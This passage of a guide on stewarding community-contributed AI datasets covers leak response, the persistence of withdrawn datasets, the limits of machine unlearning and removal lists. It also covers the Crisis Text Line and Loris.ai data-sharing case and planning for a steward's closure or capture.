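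The steward should start by pausing all downloads, which takes minutes and does little harm if the alarm is false. It then checks whether the leaked file is genuine by comparing some rows with its own copy, and works out which version and fields leaked. Finding the source is easier if each approved user received the rows in a different order, because the steward can trace a leaked copy whose rows haven't been rearranged. Users can sort the rows before running any analysis, so the order doesn't affect their results. Once the steward knows the source, it can restore access for everyone else.

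If the leak could endanger contributors, they need a warning before the steward contacts any website. Someone each contributor knows should warn her in her own language. The first message should only ask her to call about the project, because a relative or employer may see her phone. On the call, that person should tell her which of her words are in the file, whether they could identify her and where she can get help. If a community organisation holds the contact list, its staff can handle the calls.

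Next, the steward tries to get the copies removed. If it owns the copyright in the prompts or recordings, it can send the host a takedown notice without a lawyer, and large American hosts usually comply because doing so protects them from liability. Copyright probably doesn't cover ratings, so the steward has to rely on the site's privacy rules to get those removed. Some companies publish the notices they receive, so a notice shouldn't name contributors or explain why the file is dangerous.

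Finally, the steward publishes what leaked, when, how many people are affected and how it has responded, without saying where the file is. The law may require a private report sooner. Under the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk is high. Kenya's Data Protection Act has the same 72-hour limit.

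A small organisation can afford nearly all of this. With forty contributors, it might spend four hours confirming the leak, ten on calls, five on takedown notices and four on the public statement. At the $13.50 an hour that Tattle paid, those 23 hours would cost $310.50. Writing and translating the messages in advance saves time after a leak. A forensic investigation, a foreign lawsuit or a firm that watches the web for new copies usually costs too much.

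Sometimes an approved user breaks the agreement without leaking anything, for instance by training a product on the data. The steward then needs to suspend only that user, ask for a written explanation within a week, and apply the licence's termination clause.

### What happens to withdrawn datasets

Taking down the official copy of a dataset stops few people from using it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people. Two of these were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC, camera footage of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators had withdrawn both in April 2019, after critics objected to how the data was collected and what others did with it.

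| After withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Still on two file-sharing sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Software repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Scaling up the sample gives about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in a single year after the datasets were withdrawn. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it. At least 116 of them used a derived dataset, so most users no longer needed the original.

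Derivatives can also add information the original lacked. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues found for the three datasets, seven added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Someone could likewise add ethnicity labels to dialect recordings whose speakers had refused to state their ethnicity.

The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew the datasets without telling users to stop using them. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics rules, but not through an official channel, and the dataset's web page stopped working. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, a 2024 paper, notes that there is still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It gives a good example from Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets, whose page for the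 Tiny Images collection carried a warning not to use it. Papers with Code has since closed, so a steward should post such a warning in several places.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that about a third of 38,422 retracted research papers were in a collection of academic papers for training language models. In 115 of 145 cases checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Papers are easier to copy than gated datasets, but a developer who trains on an old copy of a dataset will also miss a withdrawal notice.

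A steward that withdraws a dataset should keep its page online, with the date, the reason, a plain instruction to stop using the data and a list of known derivatives. It should also write to every registered user. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) recommends registration partly for this reason.

### Taking one person's data out of a trained model

A contributor who withdraws may also want her data's influence removed from models already trained on it. Deleting her record from the dataset affects only future training. For an existing model, the developer has to retrain it without the record or try to remove the record's influence through machine unlearning.

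Retraining is the surest way to remove the influence of a row of feedback from a model. Developers usually add feedback late in a model's development, so they can often go back to a version saved before that stage instead of starting over. But if they used the row to train a reward model, they must retrain both the reward model and the chatbot that learned from its scores. Retraining a small reward model at a university may take hours, while retraining a large commercial chatbot could be very expensive.

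Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of withdrawn data by adjusting the finished model. The simplest method runs training in reverse on the withdrawn rows, which makes the model less likely to produce them, while ordinary training on other rows preserves its abilities. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) applies unlearning to preference data by reversing the effect of selected ratings on the reward model, then fine-tuning the chatbot to match. Its aim was to correct bad answers, so the method still needs testing as a way to honour withdrawals.

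Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean producing a model that nobody can readily tell from one retrained without the data. Many tests check only whether the model stops giving a particular answer, so a model can pass by refusing to answer. Rephrasing the question or training the model a little further often brings the answer back. Such tests are even less useful for ratings, because a rating changes the model's general behavior and leaves no specific sentence to test for.

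Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods for four things:

- whether the model forgot the data;
- whether it kept its other abilities;
- whether an outsider could tell what it had forgotten;
- whether the developer could produce evidence of the deletion.

No method did well on all four. Three failed only because they damaged the model's other abilities, and one kept those abilities but let outsiders detect the deletion.

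In these tests, the developer checks for deletion by comparing the old and new models. For each word of a withdrawn answer, it subtracts the logarithm of the new model's probability from the logarithm of the old model's, then averages the differences. If the old model gave every word a probability of 0.5 and the new one gives 0.05, the gap is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.3. A large gap for withdrawn answers and almost none for the rest suggests that the model changed where it should have. But the developer makes this comparison itself, and a gap doesn't prove that the new model matches one retrained without the withdrawn answers.

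Tiwary and colleagues' own method improved the scores, but it would be an odd way to honour a withdrawal, because the developer has to keep the model that the contributor wanted her data removed from. That original model still drafts every reply, and a filter rejects drafts that seem to draw on the withdrawn data.

Speech gives clearer evidence because it is practical to retrain a small recogniser for comparison. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 100 English speakers and then tried to remove five of them. It measured how well an attack could detect that the five had been in the training data, and how many of those five speakers' words the recogniser got wrong.

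| Model | Attack's success | Words wrong for the five speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Retrained without the five | 52.7% | 11.1% |
| Further training on the other 95 only | 60.5% | 8.6% |
| Training in reverse | 64.4% | 99.6% |
| The researchers' own method | 52.6% | 9.6% |

Their method's results came close to those of retraining. Training in reverse made the attack more successful and left the recogniser almost unable to recognise the speech of people who had withdrawn, which would penalise them for leaving. The test covered only five speakers reading clear English and one simple attack, so it provides little evidence about how these methods would work for a few people speaking a small language on cheap phones.

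*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning in one language mostly leaves the same content intact in others, with some carry-over between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) links the amount of carry-over to shared scripts, language families and how much of each language was in the model's early training data. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports similar gaps in three model families. A developer who removes a Luganda contributor's prompts and tests the result only in English therefore has little evidence that the content is gone in Luganda.

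Averages can hide the risk to people with unusual data. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) argues that this risk is greater than it appears. A chatbot may also keep copies of data outside the model, for example in a database it searches. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a review by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that testing a model can't establish that data has been removed from such stores or from later updates.

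Some services block outputs instead. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) describes a way to stop a voice generator from imitating people who opt out, without retraining it. The method keeps a numerical description of each of these people's voices and compares new requests with it. That may be worthwhile for an announcer who fears cloning, but someone who wants no trace of her voice kept would have to give up the protection.

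### What a steward can promise

Given this evidence, a steward shouldn't promise that a model will forget anyone. An honest promise could read:

> If you leave, we will delete your data from our copy and our backups within 30 days. We will tell every approved user to delete it and not to train on it again, and we will publish how many have confirmed. We cannot recall copies held by people we do not know. Models already trained on your data may keep some of its influence unless their developers retrain them.

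Contributors also need a simple way to check that their data is gone. Baack and colleagues point to BigCode, an open project with a tool that lets programmers check whether its training data includes their code. A contributor to a gated dataset could enter the random ID that marks her rows and see which versions contain them.

The agreement with developers can also set a yearly deadline for retraining small models without withdrawn rows. This is reasonable because one run can deal with all the year's withdrawals. Makers of large chatbots will probably refuse such a clause. If data could seriously harm someone by continuing to influence a model after withdrawal, the steward should license it for testing only.

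### Removing rows without ruining reproduction

A few withdrawals would barely change an overall result if they were random, but they seldom are. Suppose 80 of a test's 2,000 prompts are about disability, a chatbot failed on 24 of those 80, and one contributor wrote 60 of them. If she withdraws her prompts, the failure rate on the remaining 20 could be anything from 0% to 100%, so nobody can check the published figure of 30%.

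Some projects keep every old version of a dataset so that results can still be reproduced after people withdraw their data. *MONET* (2026) describes an open image dataset from which people can ask to have pictures of themselves removed, but only the latest version will change. Anyone who wants a removed picture can therefore download an earlier version. That may be tolerable for a holiday photograph, but an account of an assault should not stay available after the person who gave it has withdrawn it.

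For community data, deleting the rows from every version and publishing a list of removals is better. The list gives each row's random ID, the date, the version and a broad reason such as "withdrawn" or "wrong label". A researcher whose result differs from the published one can then see how many rows are missing and from which parts of the dataset. Before deleting the rows, the steward can rerun the main published analyses with and without them and publish both results. The steward can also hold back some prompts from the start, as *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* suggests, and use them to keep the groups balanced.

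A removal list also helps people clean their own copies. LAION, a German non-profit, withdrew a collection of over five billion image links in December 2023 after researchers found that some led to suspected child abuse images. In 2024 it released a version with 2,236 of the links removed, and others could compare this version with their copies to find which links to delete.

But the same comparison shows a hostile reader exactly which rows somebody wanted to hide. Stewards of restricted data should send the detailed list only to approved users and publish only the totals. Removing rows in monthly batches also makes it harder to link a removal to someone who has just left, though urgent cases shouldn't wait for the next batch.

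### Crisis Text Line

Good procedures don't help if the steward itself wants a use that contributors would refuse. Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. It looked like a careful steward because it removed identifying details from its transcripts, had contracts for researchers and had an ethics committee that included outside academics. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer whose own messages are in the data, recounts in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* that from February 2016 the organization's page for researchers promised "no commercial use. Never ever ever". By the end of July 2017 the promise had disappeared from the site.

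That November, Crisis Text Line's founder set up Loris.ai and ran both organisations. Loris received a licence to use the transcripts in January 2018 and developed software to help customer service staff respond to people's moods. It later advertised that its AI drew on "nearly 200 million messages", according to BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris and had the right to a board seat.

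People who texted the helpline received an automatic reply with a link to its terms of service. The board member danah boyd knew that nobody in a crisis would read them. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), boyd explains that the board had refused to sell data to insurers and others, but was struggling to fund the service. Some directors hoped that the shares in Loris would pay for it. boyd voted for the plan hoping that teaching more people to handle a crisis would reduce the need for a helpline. These motives were decent, but they made it easier for the board to approve a use of the data that could benefit its own organisation.

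The outside checks were weak. The ethics committee reported to the organisation's chief data scientist, and one member said nobody had told the committee about Loris. Crisis Text Line defended itself by quoting the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, which had called it "a model steward of personal data". *The Verge* (2022) includes EPIC's reply that it had based this praise on a conversation about academic research, not a technical review. EPIC also objected that removing names didn't make the commercial use acceptable.

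The board froze the arrangement after staff raised wider concerns in 2020, but didn't end it. Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and three days later Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data it had. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced the decision but didn't say how many conversations Loris had received. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, the current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), adds that the organisation required Loris to return or delete the data and made no money from the arrangement. Neither statement mentions the models Loris had already built. Contentsquare (2025), an analytics company, has since bought Loris, so anything those models learned from the messages may now be part of Contentsquare's products.

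None of these accounts reports that anyone identified a texter. The harm was to trust, which is serious if it makes someone hesitate before asking for help. Shout, a British helpline, used the same software, but its contract let Crisis Text Line use its data only to run and improve the service. Both organisations say that Loris never received Shout's data.

A steward's rule on conflicts of interest should cover any company that it partly owns. The steward should also never weaken a promise about data it already holds without asking the contributors. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) suggests that the main mistake may have been to rule out commercial sharing and then allow it.

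### When the steward closes, is sold or changes sides

A steward can also run out of money or change owners. The agreement with contributors should therefore name a successor and a backup, both of which have agreed in writing to keep the same terms. A developer that uses the data is a bad choice for either role. Contributors should have at least 60 days to withdraw before the data moves.

The handover needs triggers that outsiders can check, such as a missed annual report, 90 days without a reply to requests, or a sale of the organisation. Bankruptcy comes too late to be the only trigger, because an administrator may by then regard the data as something to sell, and American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that takes effect only because of a bankruptcy. Property that trustees hold for others is usually safer from creditors, which is one practical advantage of a trust.

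Capture is harder to detect because everything may still appear to work. Suppose three new board members have ties to a speech company, and the steward starts to approve uses that contributors had ruled out. The steward won't trigger its own replacement, so the agreement can give that power to outsiders. For instance, it can let the community organisation and the person who hears appeals jointly order a handover after publishing their reasons.

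The successor also needs the data, which a failing steward may have lost or may refuse to hand over. A second institution should hold an encrypted copy in escrow, to be released only under agreed conditions. The steward can split the key into three parts, any two of which open the file, and give one each to the community organisation, a university and a lawyer. Whenever someone withdraws, the steward must replace the escrowed copy, or the successor will receive the withdrawn rows. A yearly test will show whether the file still opens. A reserve of about $4,000 would pay for a year of reviews for a small gated dataset while the successor finds its own funding.

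If no successor takes the data, it must be either closed or opened by default. Closing it keeps the promise under which people contributed, and can be reversed later. But it also ends outside checks on existing models, whose developers may still have copies of the data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit often sets research back without solving the dataset's problems, and prefers a stricter licence. Opening the data would let everyone examine it and end any company's exclusive advantage, but nobody could undo the harm to a contributor it exposed.

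Each default also gives somebody a reason to want the steward to fail. A company that wants the data for free gains if the data is opened, and one that wants to avoid an audit gains if it is closed. It is best to decide field by field. Fields that were already public should go to a permanent archive, along with the documentation, request log and removal list. Restricted fields should close, with the escrowed copy sealed for five years so that a court, regulator or approved auditor can still use it to examine a model trained on them. After that, the holders should delete the copy, except for the rows of contributors who chose at the start to have theirs opened.
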